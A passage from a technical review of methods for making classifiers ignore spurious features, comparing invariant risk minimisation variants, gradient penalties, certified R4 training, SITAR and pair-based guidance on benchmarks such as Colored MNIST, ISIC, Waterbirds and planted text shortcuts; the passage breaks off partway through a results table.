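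The penalty could penalise the colour rule on Colored MNIST because the rule's confidence was 85%, while its accuracy was 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other. A network that has memorised the exceptions to the rule has a training accuracy of 100% in both environments and a confidence close to 100%, so this mismatch nearly disappears. Raising the penalty weight does not solve the problem, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows above about 1.3, and the network can therefore reduce the penalty by enlarging its logits. At a penalty weight of one million, the penalty term is 0.2 for a margin of 10 and about $2\times10^{-9}$ for a margin of 20.

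The penalty would be much larger on new images from the same environment. If the network predicts from colour with logits of $\pm10$ on these images, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the wrong predictions add about 1 to the average gradient. The squared gradient is then nearly five million times its value on the training data. Computing the penalty on held-out images might therefore help, but only until the network has fitted those as well.

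*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves a general form of this result. If the summed training loss is at most $\delta$, and the gradient of an environment's loss with respect to the multiplier changes at a rate of at most $L$, then the squared gradient is at most $2L\delta$. This is because one gradient step on the multiplier would lower the loss by at least the squared gradient divided by $2L$, and the loss cannot fall below zero. A classifier with a low training loss therefore has a small penalty, whichever features it uses.

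The bound is uninformative in environments where the loss is high. Suppose colour agrees with the label on every training example in both environments, and the classifier uses only colour, with a logit of 10. The training penalty is $2\times10^{-7}$. In an environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the gradient is about 9, so the penalty is about 81. This can happen without memorisation if the training environments are too alike. When Yoshida and Slavakis ran IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, the training penalty approached zero, but test accuracy stayed below that of their modified versions.

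Those versions square each example's gradient before averaging, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. To imitate environments more extreme than the observed ones, they then either add the variance of the penalty across environments (v-IRMv1) or give the worst environment extra weight and the others possibly negative weight (mm-IRMv1). In a simulated regression with similar environments, mm-IRMv1 cut the mean squared weight on the spurious inputs from 0.46 to 0.21 (the correct value is zero). On Colored MNIST, v-IRMv1 raised test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. mm-IRMv1 was less stable in large networks, which Yoshida and Slavakis attribute to abrupt changes in which environment is worst.

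These changes make better use of limited diversity, but they don't fix the other failures. At a margin of 10, each example's squared gradient is only $2\times10^{-7}$, so the new penalties also vanish once the network fits every example. Stopping the cancellation doesn't solve the two-bit problem either. Label noise gives even the shape rule a penalty of 0.46 there, summed over the two environments, compared with 0.20 for the colour-using solution. The variance term favours the shape rule, but it reverses this order only if its weight exceeds about 3,000.

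Even a better penalty may not be enough. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) consider linear classifiers with far more input dimensions than examples. The inputs are Gaussian with mean $y(\mu_c+\theta\mu_s)$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment. They prove that, for suitable signal strengths, any learning rule that separates the training data with a positive margin has an error rate of at least 50% in some environment, with probability at least 99%. In the same setting, a two-stage method that does not require separating the data achieves an error rate as low as desired.

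Some invariant classifiers separate the data in this setting, but no method can identify them. In so many dimensions, the useful part of the learned weights is a combination of the training examples. Every example from the environment with $\theta=1$ contains $\mu_s$, and a classifier must put enough weight on these examples to separate all the data. The theorem covers only a linear model, but Wald and colleagues expect rules that fail there to fail in harder cases. If they are right, the remedy has to stop the network from fitting all the training data. Yoshida and Slavakis describe one approach that prunes the network to limit what it can fit and another that uses Bayesian inference to reduce overfitting. Neither addresses the cancellation in the two-bit problem.

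When the core feature determines the label, as an animal's shape does, a classifier can use the background and still satisfy even the full IRM constraint. Shape alone fixes the label, so the average label given both shape and background is the same in every country, which is all the constraint requires of a representation that keeps both. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), Ahuja and colleagues proposed an information bottleneck for this case, which limits how much information the representation carries and so favors dropping a redundant background. But if the background also determined the label in every training environment, the bottleneck could just as well drop the shape.

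### Invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear classifier that comes close to satisfying the IRM penalty without overfitting any sample. They keep the Gaussian model from their linear theorem, with the variance of the $d_s$ spurious features set to 1, but let the input be any invertible function of the core and spurious features.

Their representation draws a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$, with $\epsilon>1$, around each training environment's spurious mean for each class. Inside the balls it outputs only the core features. Outside, it outputs everything, and the last step is the one that ERM would choose. In high dimensions almost all Gaussian samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from their mean, so the share of training data outside the balls is at most

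$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_s\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

Only a fraction $p$ of examples contribute to the gradient beyond what the invariant predictor would, so the penalty is of order $p^2$. With $d_s=1{,}000$ spurious dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$, $p$ is about $3\times10^{-14}$. Distinguishing this classifier from the invariant predictor would take a number of samples exponential in $d_s$.

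If a new environment's spurious mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the classifier behaves like ERM. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term for the examples that still fall inside.

Input-gradient penalties do not rule out this construction either, because its output does not depend on the spurious features inside the balls. As with the locally constant functions discussed earlier, the training data do not constrain the classifier outside the balls. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises the variance of the loss across environments. They prove that such a classifier exists and scores well, but their theorem does not address whether gradient descent would find one.

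*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) attributes the tiny penalty to the scale of the representation. Let $M = \mathbb E_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]$, and let $u$ be the difference between the current last step and the best one for the environment. For squared error, retraining the last step would reduce the loss by $u^\top Mu$, while the IRMv1 penalty is proportional to $\|Mu\|^2$. Along a direction where $M$ has a small eigenvalue $\mu$, the reduction is proportional to $\mu$ and the penalty to $\mu^2$. In the construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the spurious coordinates are nonzero in only a share $p$ of the data, so $\mu$ is of order $p$ and the penalty can be arbitrarily small.

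Their replacement, IRMv2, directly penalises the achievable reduction in loss. A second version, IRMv1A, keeps the old penalty but gives it more weight when the smallest eigenvalue is small. Both correct the distortion, and Khezeli and colleagues prove that an exactly invariant linear solution ignores the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments are diverse enough. However, the counterexample still holds, because the reduction in loss is still of order $p$, and a penalty of order $3\times10^{-14}$ is as useless in practice as its square.

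The experimental results for IRMv2 are mixed. On a simulated cow and camel problem, IRMv2 had error rates of 45%, 35% and 23% in three environments, while IRMv1 stayed near 50%. But a reference model trained without the spurious correlation did worse than IRMv2 in two of the three environments, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. On Colored MNIST with colour reversed, IRMv2 was 9.8% accurate, the same as ERM. Even when Khezeli and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test environment, IRMv2 reached only 20.9%, compared with 63.3% for IRMv1.

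## Experiments that penalise sensitivity to marked or inferred spurious features

Unlike IRM, an input-gradient penalty works with data from a single environment, but a person must mark the spurious feature or an algorithm must infer it. Most experiments with these penalties use images in which that feature is easy to mark, so they show how well the method works when the feature is already mostly identified.

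Four datasets recur in these experiments. In Decoy-MNIST, each training image contains a digit and a decoy, a plain area whose shade or colour indicates the label. The mask marks the decoy. ISIC contains 2,282 photographs of cancerous skin lesions and 19,372 of harmless ones. About half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, so a classifier can learn that a patch means no cancer. The plant dataset contains photographs of leaves, about half of them infected with a leaf-spot disease. The nutrient solution behind the leaf also predicts the label, and the mask covers the whole background. Salient ImageNet consists of ordinary photographs with annotator-approved markings of core and spurious regions.

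The groups used to calculate worst-group accuracy differ between datasets. On ISIC, they are cancerous lesions, harmless lesions with a patch and harmless lesions without one. On Decoy-MNIST and the leaf dataset, the groups are the classes, and the test images have an altered decoy or background.

### Decoy-MNIST in a hard and an easy version

Two papers report very different results for the masked gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues on Decoy-MNIST. In the table, "worst-case search" means adversarial training on the masked region, and "interval bounds" means training on a guaranteed range of outputs. The R4 methods penalise the gradient over a neighbourhood of each training point, and only Cert-R4 uses certified bounds. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations between runs.

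| Training method | Heo and colleagues | Ghitu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.5 ± 5.4 | 22.4 ± 1.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 5.9 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 ± 0.3 | – |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 ± 2.0 | 83.7 ± 4.2 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4 | – |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Adv-R4 | – | 89.5 ± 1.2 |
| Cert-R4 | – | 94.7 ± 0.4 |

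Heo and colleagues made their version harder because every method had done about equally well on an earlier one. They enlarged the decoy until it filled half the image, next to the digit, and randomly swapped the two halves. In their test images, the decoy has the colour of another randomly chosen label. Ghitu and colleagues used a small grey patch in a random corner as the decoy, and in their test images its shade is unrelated to the label. They also used a shallower network. With standard training, their network classified 64% of the test images correctly, compared with 15% in Heo and colleagues' version.

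The size of the decoy probably explains much of the difference for the gradient penalty. In the linear example with many noisy copies of the label, the penalty weight had to grow in proportion to the number of marked inputs, and here such copies fill half the image. Heo and colleagues attribute the jump from about 50% to 95.8% to complementary faults: the gradient penalty weakened the response to the digit as well as to the decoy, while training with interval bounds left some of the response to the decoy in place.

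The combined method depended on both the penalty weight and the perturbation radius. With a radius of 3, penalty weights between 0.1 and 5 gave worst-group accuracies from 88% to 96%, but a negligible weight of 0.0001 gave 57%. With the penalty weight at 1, reducing the radius to 0.1 cut the accuracy to 30%. This would be expected if the perturbation must be large enough to change one decoy colour into another before it can reveal the shortcut. The gradient penalty alone was also sensitive to its settings. Six penalty weights between 5 and 1,000 gave accuracies from 21.5% to 36.2%, all below the 46.2% in the main results, where Heo and colleagues also tuned weight decay.

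They chose these settings on validation images in which the decoy was already misleading. Someone who has only the training distribution cannot do this. The results therefore indicate how well the methods can work with good settings more than how well they would work for a user who has no such images.

Small differences between methods also deserve little weight. Combining interval bounds with the gradient penalty reached 95.0% on the hard version but only 88.1% on the easy one, so architecture and tuning must account for at least 6.9 points.

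Ghitu and colleagues also planted a shortcut in film reviews. They put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in each test review. After standard training, BERT, a pretrained language model, had a worst-group accuracy of 0.1%. The gradient penalty raised this to 64.7% (standard deviation 19.7 points), and Adv-R4 raised it to 83.0% (standard deviation 12.3 points). The penalty can evidently work on words, even though no training examples lie between one word and another, but it works unreliably.

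### Skin lesions and leaves

On the photographs, the gains are smaller and the runs vary more. The figures are again worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Training method | ISIC, Heo | ISIC, Ghitu | Leaves, Heo | Leaves, Ghitu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 51.7 ± 3.1 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 60.2 ± 7.4 | 63.0 ± 4.1 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Interval bounds | 64.2 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 11.7 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 72.4 ± 21.2 |
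| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 65.2 ± 1.8 | 70.9 ± 2.1 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Rand-R4 | – | 78.2 ± 4.5 | – | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Adv-R4 | – | 66.7 ± 1.9 | – | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Cert-R4 | – | 71.5 ± 9.2 | – | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Heo and colleagues measured a gain of about four points from the gradient penalty on ISIC over three runs, which is within the noise. Ghitu and colleagues measured a gain of eleven points, but average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. On the leaf dataset, Heo and colleagues found a clear gain. Ghitu and colleagues found one about as large, but the standard deviation was larger than the gain. The best method also changes with the dataset. Rand-R4, which samples random perturbations, ranks first on ISIC but near the bottom on the leaf dataset.

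The ISIC results by group also leave it unclear whether the gradient penalty made the classifier rely less on the patch. With standard training, Heo and colleagues' classifier was right on 55.9% of harmless lesions without a patch and 79.6% of cancerous lesions. With the gradient penalty, it was right on 67.1% and 63.2%. A classifier that used the patch exactly as before but called fewer lesions cancerous would also gain accuracy on the first group and lose it on the second. Adding worst-case search to the penalty raised both accuracies, to 69.6% and 70.4%, which a change of threshold alone is less likely to explain.

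Removing the patch is a more direct test. Heo and colleagues took images of harmless lesions with a patch and painted over the patch in the image's mean colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for classifiers trained with worst-case search, from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained with interval bounds, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for those trained with both interval bounds and the gradient penalty. Even the best of these classifiers changed its answer on about one image in six, whereas a functionally invariant classifier would change none. The standard deviations after removal range from 9.5 to 17 points, and the comparison doesn't include standard training or the gradient penalty alone. The masks may also miss a second shortcut, since lesions with a patch consistently appear at a smaller scale, and Heo and colleagues suspect that this makes them easier to classify.

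For the leaves, there were no photographs from outside the laboratory. The main test therefore uses laboratory photographs with the background replaced by a single average pixel value. That tests whether the classifier can do without the background, but a classifier could pass it and still respond to other backgrounds. Heo and colleagues also added random noise of increasing strength to the background:

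| Training method | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 10 | Noise variance 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.5 ± 2.0 | 38.1 ± 4.8 | 22.0 ± 3.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1 ± 1.8 | 53.4 ± 4.3 | 34.8 ± 1.8 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 60.6 ± 4.8 | 50.8 ± 2.4 |

With weak noise, the gradient penalty does as well as the combination. As stronger noise moves the images further from the training data, the penalty's accuracy falls much faster than the combination's. The theory predicts this pattern for a penalty that flattens the classifier only near the training points. The result is probably the best evidence on photographs that the difference between local insensitivity and functional invariance matters in practice.

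### Salient ImageNet

Heo and colleagues used about 600 images and six classes from Salient ImageNet, including gorillas and dragonflies. They measured relative core sensitivity, which is based on the difference between accuracy when noise covers the spurious regions and accuracy when noise covers the core regions. This difference is divided by the largest difference possible given the average of the two accuracies. The score is zero when both kinds of noise reduce accuracy equally, and its maximum is 100.

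A pretrained network with standard fine-tuning already scored 47.9, so it relied mainly on the core regions. The gradient penalty raised the score to 52.5 but cut ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. With strong noise on the spurious regions, the penalised classifier lost 6 points of accuracy and the standard one lost 9. The standard classifier was still more accurate on the noisy images (87.5% against 82.2%) because its ordinary accuracy was higher to begin with.

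Adding worst-case search removed most of this drop in accuracy. The combination scored 65.0, with 94.6% ordinary accuracy and 93.8% on the noisy images. Ghitu and colleagues, who used more images, found a similar pattern. The gradient penalty raised the score by 3 points but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while Adv-R4 raised the score by 20 points without lowering accuracy. Heo and colleagues report no spread and tested on only a quarter of their images, about 150, so their smaller differences reflect only a handful of photographs.

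### Missing masks, wrong masks and weight decay

Masks that mark spurious regions are slow to make by hand, so it matters how many a method needs. Ghitu and colleagues removed the masks from a growing share of the Decoy-MNIST training images. Worst-group accuracy fell quickly for the gradient penalty and for training with interval bounds, while Cert-R4 kept its accuracy until there were no masks left.

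However, Ghitu and colleagues had reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. When they had earlier left it unchanged, the accuracy of the methods that used weight decay hardly depended on the number of masks. Changing the weight decay while keeping the masks fixed did change accuracy. The fall in accuracy therefore seems to come from weaker weight decay rather than the missing masks. They suggest that in many earlier methods, weight decay may be what actually controls reliance on the shortcut, or is at least indispensable.

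The ERM baseline in their main comparison had no regularisation, so the rise from 22.4% to 85.4% on Decoy-MNIST is the joint effect of the gradient penalty and weight decay. The theory predicted that the penalty needs a smooth model, but weight decay may also work against this shortcut directly. To read the label from the patch, a network has to tell ten shades of grey apart using a few pixels, which probably takes larger weights than recognising a digit spread over many pixels. Adding a run with weight decay alone to the main comparison would have separated the two effects.

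Cert-R4 is an exception, since Ghitu and colleagues trained it without weight decay on this dataset, and its accuracy collapsed only when it had no masks. But its accuracy dropped rapidly when they changed the number of layers in the network.

Ghitu and colleagues also corrupted the masks in four ways. Shrinking them had little effect on R4. Enlarging them did the most damage, because an enlarged mask also covers part of the core feature, which the penalty then suppresses along with the spurious one. Moving the masks, slightly or far, also did harm, particularly on a set of skin images with large planted patches. They conclude that designers should work on making masks accurate before adding more. For the older methods, accuracy fell at nearly the same rate whatever the type of error, which again suggests that most of their benefit did not come from the masks.

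Automatic masks save labour, but they can be wrong. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) compared masks from SAM, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images, with masks from a component fitted to the classification task. SAM's masks could include irrelevant regions, and training on them could reduce accuracy.

For some shortcuts no accurate mask exists. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) blanked out the image regions that contributed most to a model's shortcut predictions. Accuracy often held up or improved, but another performance measure got worse on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, and for one of two architectures on ISIC. This suggests that evidence of the disease and the shortcut overlap in the image. A hospital's stain, for example, colours the tumour as well as the tissue around it, so no mask can separate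 the stain from the tumour.

### Penalties that cover core features too

An enlarged mask is a mild case of a more general problem, in which the designer cannot tell which penalised features are spurious. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies this problem in linear models, where the coefficient on a feature is the input gradient along it, so a penalty on squared coefficients is an input-gradient penalty. Local insensitivity and functional invariance also coincide in these models, because the gradient is the same at every input, including those between training points.

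The models use three kinds of feature: known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts. Known concepts are core features that the designer has identified, and the penalty does not apply to them. Unknown concepts are core features that nobody has identified. Because these are mixed up with the shortcuts, the penalty has to cover both.

One of their simulations shows what can go wrong. The target is

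$$y=4c_1-\tfrac12c_2+u_1+2u_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are known concepts, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unknown ones, and all four are independent with variance 1. In training, the shortcut is $s=-\tfrac12c_2+u_1+2u_2$. The target therefore also equals $4c_1+s$, and a model can fit the training data exactly with any share $t$ of the unknown concepts' contribution passing through the shortcut. At test, the shortcut is random, so any $t$ above zero causes errors.

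The penalty determines which of these models is selected. Because the inputs are standardised and $s$ has variance 5.25, the coefficient on $s$ is $\sqrt{5.25}\,t\approx2.29t$. The coefficients on $u_1$ and $u_2$ are $1-t$ and $2(1-t)$.

- A penalty on absolute values (L1, or lasso) charges $3(1-t)+2.29t$. This is smallest at $t=1$, where the model uses only the shortcut.
- A penalty on squares (L2, or ridge) charges $5(1-t)^2+5.25t^2$. This is smallest at $t\approx0.49$, where about half of the contribution passes through the shortcut.
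- If the squared coefficient on the shortcut counts 1,000 times as much as the others, the minimum moves to $t\approx0.001$.

Hong and colleagues observed the same three outcomes in training. The L1 penalty leads the model to use the shortcut because one feature can replace two. When the shortcut depended only on known concepts, all the penalties worked, since the model could get the same information from unpenalised features.

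They also state a proposition that the L2 penalty never increases the size of the coefficient on a shortcut. Adding a little independent noise to $s$ in the example gives a counterexample. Ordinary least squares then gives $s$ a coefficient of exactly zero, because the four concepts already determine the target, but the L2 penalty moves weight onto $s$. The proof shows that the penalty shrinks the coefficients in a rotated set of coordinates, which does not mean that each original coefficient shrinks.

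Another of their own simulations supports this. They raised the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown concept from about zero to 0.41. The test mean squared error fell from 0.76 to 0.24 without a penalty, but rose from 0.0001 to 1.48 with L2. With EYE, a penalty that combines the L1 and L2 forms to favour known concepts, it rose from 0.20 to 5.89. With L1, the error stayed near zero until the highest correlation, where it was no lower than without a penalty. So the same penalty can be the best of the three in one dataset and the worst in another, depending on correlations that the designer may not know.

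The method that worked throughout their simulations was a causal-effect penalty, which in principle estimates each feature's effect on the target and penalises features with small effects more heavily. In these experiments, though, Hong and colleagues set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1 by hand, which amounts to marking the shortcut. The results confirm that a penalty works in a linear model once somebody has identified the right feature, but they do not show whether estimation could identify it.

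Results on real data varied similarly. On a version of Colored MNIST, suitable penalties reduced the weight on colour and improved test performance, but the known concepts came from a network that had already learned shape by training on digits with random colours. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the shortcut. Penalties strong enough to suppress this shortcut also harmed prediction. Every penalty except the causal-effect one pushed the weights on unknown concepts towards zero.

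Hong and colleagues also found that the penalties failed in a neural network, even when the shortcut depended only on known concepts. This result is weaker evidence about input-gradient penalties, because Hong and colleagues penalised the first layer's weights. Later layers can amplify a small first-layer weight, so in a network that weight is no longer the input gradient.

### Guessing the spurious direction from its correlation with the label

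Pal and colleagues' method, SITAR, sets the penalty weights automatically by adding the most noise to the latent coordinates that correlate most with the label. On Colored MNIST, they varied how often colour agreed with the label in training and kept the settings the same throughout. In the test data, colour agreed with the label 10% of the time. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Agreement of colour and label in training | ERM | LfF | SITAR |
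|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8 | 58.5 | 69.9 |
| 70% | 66.7 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| 90% | 27.3 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.3 |

The most impressive result is in the last row, where colour and label always agree in training. Methods such as LfF give extra weight to examples in which colour misleads, and here there are none. SITAR still came within five points of the 75% that a perfect shape rule would reach.

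The first two rows test the assumption that the strongest correlate is the spurious feature. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so colour is the weaker predictor at 50% and 70%. If SITAR compared whole features, it should add the most noise to shape in these cases and lose accuracy. It lost about four points against ERM at 50% and none at 70%. This is probably because colour occupies one latent coordinate, while shape is spread over several. The method therefore seems to suppress predictors that occupy a single coordinate, whether or not they are spurious.

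A sharper test would use a core feature that fits into one coordinate, such as colour in Lin and colleagues' second version of Colored MNIST, where shape is the unstable feature. SITAR's rule would presumably add the most noise to colour there, as it does in the original version, and suppress the feature it should keep. Pal and colleagues did not run such a test.

When the latent coordinates were poorly separated, SITAR's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of a classifier that follows colour. Equal noise on all coordinates did not help. Removing the consistency term brought the method back to the level of ERM, so noise alone did not help either. The expansion given earlier suggests why noise alone is too weak. The consistency term contributes $f_j^2$ to the penalty on coordinate $j$, while the noisy prediction loss contributes only $\tfrac12\ell''f_j^2$. For the logistic loss, $\ell''$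 is at most $\tfrac14$, so the prediction loss's contribution is at least eight times smaller, and it almost vanishes where the classifier is confident.

Photographs are harder to separate into coordinates. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Pal and colleagues trained on it from pixels, with every bird on its usual background. SITAR's worst-group accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 23.9% for ERM. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the classifier still followed the background for most birds in the worst group. SITAR did better on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Its worst-group accuracy there was 58.9%, compared with 27.5% for ERM.

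In a second experiment on Waterbirds, with features from a pretrained network, SITAR reached 87.3%. Pal and colleagues take this to confirm that the pixel version failed because its coordinates were poorly separated. But they also changed the training data to include some birds on the wrong background, used larger images, and chose the model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. ERM's score also rose, from 23.9% to 72.6%. JTT (just train twice), which retrains with extra weight on the examples that a first model got wrong, reached 86.7%, so SITAR has little advantage over a simpler method when the training data contain counterexamples to the shortcut.

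Camelyon17 tests the correlation rule on shortcuts other than objects or colours. On two unseen hospitals, SITAR was 83.3% accurate and ERM 81.6%. This 1.7-point difference is smaller than SITAR's standard deviation of 2.1 points.

### Pairs that differ in the spurious feature

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of examples to specify what a classifier should ignore, which is more direct than using masks or correlations. Each pair shows the same content with two values of the spurious feature, such as the same digit in red and in green. Training compares the outputs at these two values, $s$ and $s'$, so it targets functional invariance without relying on the slope at either one.

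The method makes two updates at each training step. The first follows a "corrective gradient", the gradient of a pair loss with respect to the network's weights rather than its input. The pair loss measures how much the contribution of each last-layer feature to each class differs within a pair. A second term keeps examples of different classes apart, because a network could satisfy the first term perfectly by giving every image the same output. The second update reduces the ordinary classification loss. If the predicted classes disagree in too many pairs, the program shrinks this second update to a fraction of the first.

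On Colored MNIST, Surner and colleagues reached 72.8% accuracy with 1,208 pairs, about 3% of the training data. A network trained on grey images reached 73.1%, so there was almost no room for improvement. With only 40 pairs, they reached 67.6%. They tuned the settings on images split off from the test distribution, as Heo and colleagues had done on Decoy-MNIST, so the same caution applies.

Training on pairs had its largest lead over competing methods on Waterbirds-100, where every training bird appears on its usual background. With 124 pairs, made by pasting birds onto the opposite background, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for ERM. A competing method penalises attributions (scores for how much each pixel contributes) outside a box around the bird, and the best of its three versions reached 56.1%. That version multiplies each pixel by its input gradient,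 so it is closely related to the masked penalty. When the task was to recognise the background and ignore the bird, this version scored 56.5%, compared with 62.7% for ERM and 86.7% for training on pairs.

The comparison is uneven because the pairs include images from the missing group, waterbirds pasted onto land, which the other methods lack. The term that separates the classes also uses the labels of these images. Some of the gain may come simply from having 124 such images, so a natural baseline would be a network trained in the ordinary way with the same images added. Even so, the result suggests that a few counterexamples can help more than a mask on every image.

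This works best when the spurious feature can be changed without altering the rest of the image. That is easy for digits and for birds pasted onto backgrounds. For CelebA, Surner and colleagues used an image-editing model to change the apparent gender of a portrait while keeping the hair colour, but the edits also altered hairstyles and left artefacts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. JTT reached 81.1% without paired images, and a method that uses group labels to minimise the worst group's loss reached 88.9%.

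## Experiments with spurious correlations planted across environments

IRM needs neither masks nor pairs, but it does need training environments in which the spurious feature's link to the label differs. Researchers usually test it by planting a shortcut, varying its strength between two training environments and reversing it at test. Colored MNIST set this pattern. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on it, ten times with each method, and obtained these accuracies in per cent:

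| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Perfect shape rule | 75 | 75 |

One can estimate how much each network still used colour from its accuracy at different rates of agreement between colour and label. Suppose a network reads shape with accuracy $a$, and follows colour in a share $q$ of the images where the two features conflict. If colour agrees with the label with probability $p$, the network's accuracy is $a+q(p-a)$, which is linear in $p$ with slope $q$. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) gives accuracies on fresh images at agreement rates of 90%, 80% and 10%, which are 88.6%, 79.7% and 16.4% for ERM, and 71.4%, 70.8% and 66.9% for IRMv1. Both sets lie close to a line, with $q$ about 0.9 for ERM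 and 0.06 for IRMv1, so IRMv1 removed most but not all of the reliance on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the average label at a given score still differed between environments, mainly at extreme scores, and they suspect that too few images had such scores.

The choice of settings favoured IRM. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. The settings for ERM were arbitrary. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 random draws from the same ranges, using squared error. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, so the selection does not fully explain its advantage. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments did worse at test than a classifier that always outputs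 zero, so it would have been hard to find a good network without access to the test environment.

Tuning on the test environment has since become standard for this dataset, as *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) acknowledges. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* instead chose the penalty weight using held-out data from the training environments.

### Why IRMv1 starts with ordinary training

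According to *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023), the original work trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data). The first 190 were a warm-up, after which the penalty took its full weight of one million.

The way the penalty varies with the logit suggests why the warm-up matters. An untrained network's scores are near zero, and so is its penalty. To reach the shape rule, its logit must grow to 1.10. About halfway there, the network is underconfident in both environments and the squared gradient reaches 0.004 in each. With a penalty weight of 10,000, that adds about 40 to each environment's loss, while the shape rule's loss is only 0.13 lower than the zero predictor's. A large weight can therefore hold a network near zero before it has learned to recognise digits. Ordinary training during the warm-up gets the network past this barrier, but it teaches the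 network to use colour first.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested how much nine methods for avoiding shortcuts, including IRMv1, depend on the network's starting point. They tried each method with five penalty weights, and all nine failed from a random start. IRMv1 reached 54.0% test accuracy from a random start and 68.9% when it followed the best amount of ordinary training, which they chose using test accuracy. With too much ordinary training, some methods lost more than 20 points.

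Another experiment started from a network that already had the right solution because it had been trained on images without colour. When this network was trained further with the largest penalty weight considered for each method, it drifted towards using colour. For IRMv1, this agrees with the earlier calculation that the optimal solution uses some colour at any finite penalty weight.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues give the network a range of features before applying any penalty. They train one network, split the training data into the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong, and train a second network that must do well on both groups, so it cannot simply repeat the first one's shortcut. A third network then learns to reproduce the outputs of both, so its representation contains the features of each. When they froze this representation and trained only the last layer, test accuracy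 was 69.9% with IRMv1 and 35.6% with ERM. When IRMv1 could also change the representation, its accuracy was 66.5%. On a version of the data where shape predicts the label better than colour, the frozen representation gave 80.3% with IRMv1 and 71.7% with ERM.

### Three ways to plant a shortcut in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) also froze the representation, this time for text. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear layer on top. ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same weights with the same optimiser, so any difference in accuracy comes from the objective. A linear classifier is also a favourable case for IRMv1 in theory.

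The tasks were to tell helpful from unhelpful Amazon book reviews, to sort AG News articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions on IMDB. Each dataset contained between about 87,000 and 128,000 texts. Grunenwald and colleagues planted a shortcut in each by three mechanisms:

- Label-generated: they put a word associated with the class, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. The word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none at test. They first flipped 20% of the training labels, so that the genuine content would not dominate.
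- Confounding: a hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% and 10% of the time in training and always at test.
- Selection bias: they inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing property matched the label in 70% and 90% of cases in training and never at test. The property was the star rating for the book reviews and the length of the text for the other two datasets.

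The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs, on held-out data with the shortcut intact and on test data with the shortcut reversed.

| Mechanism and dataset | ERM, intact | IRM, intact | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
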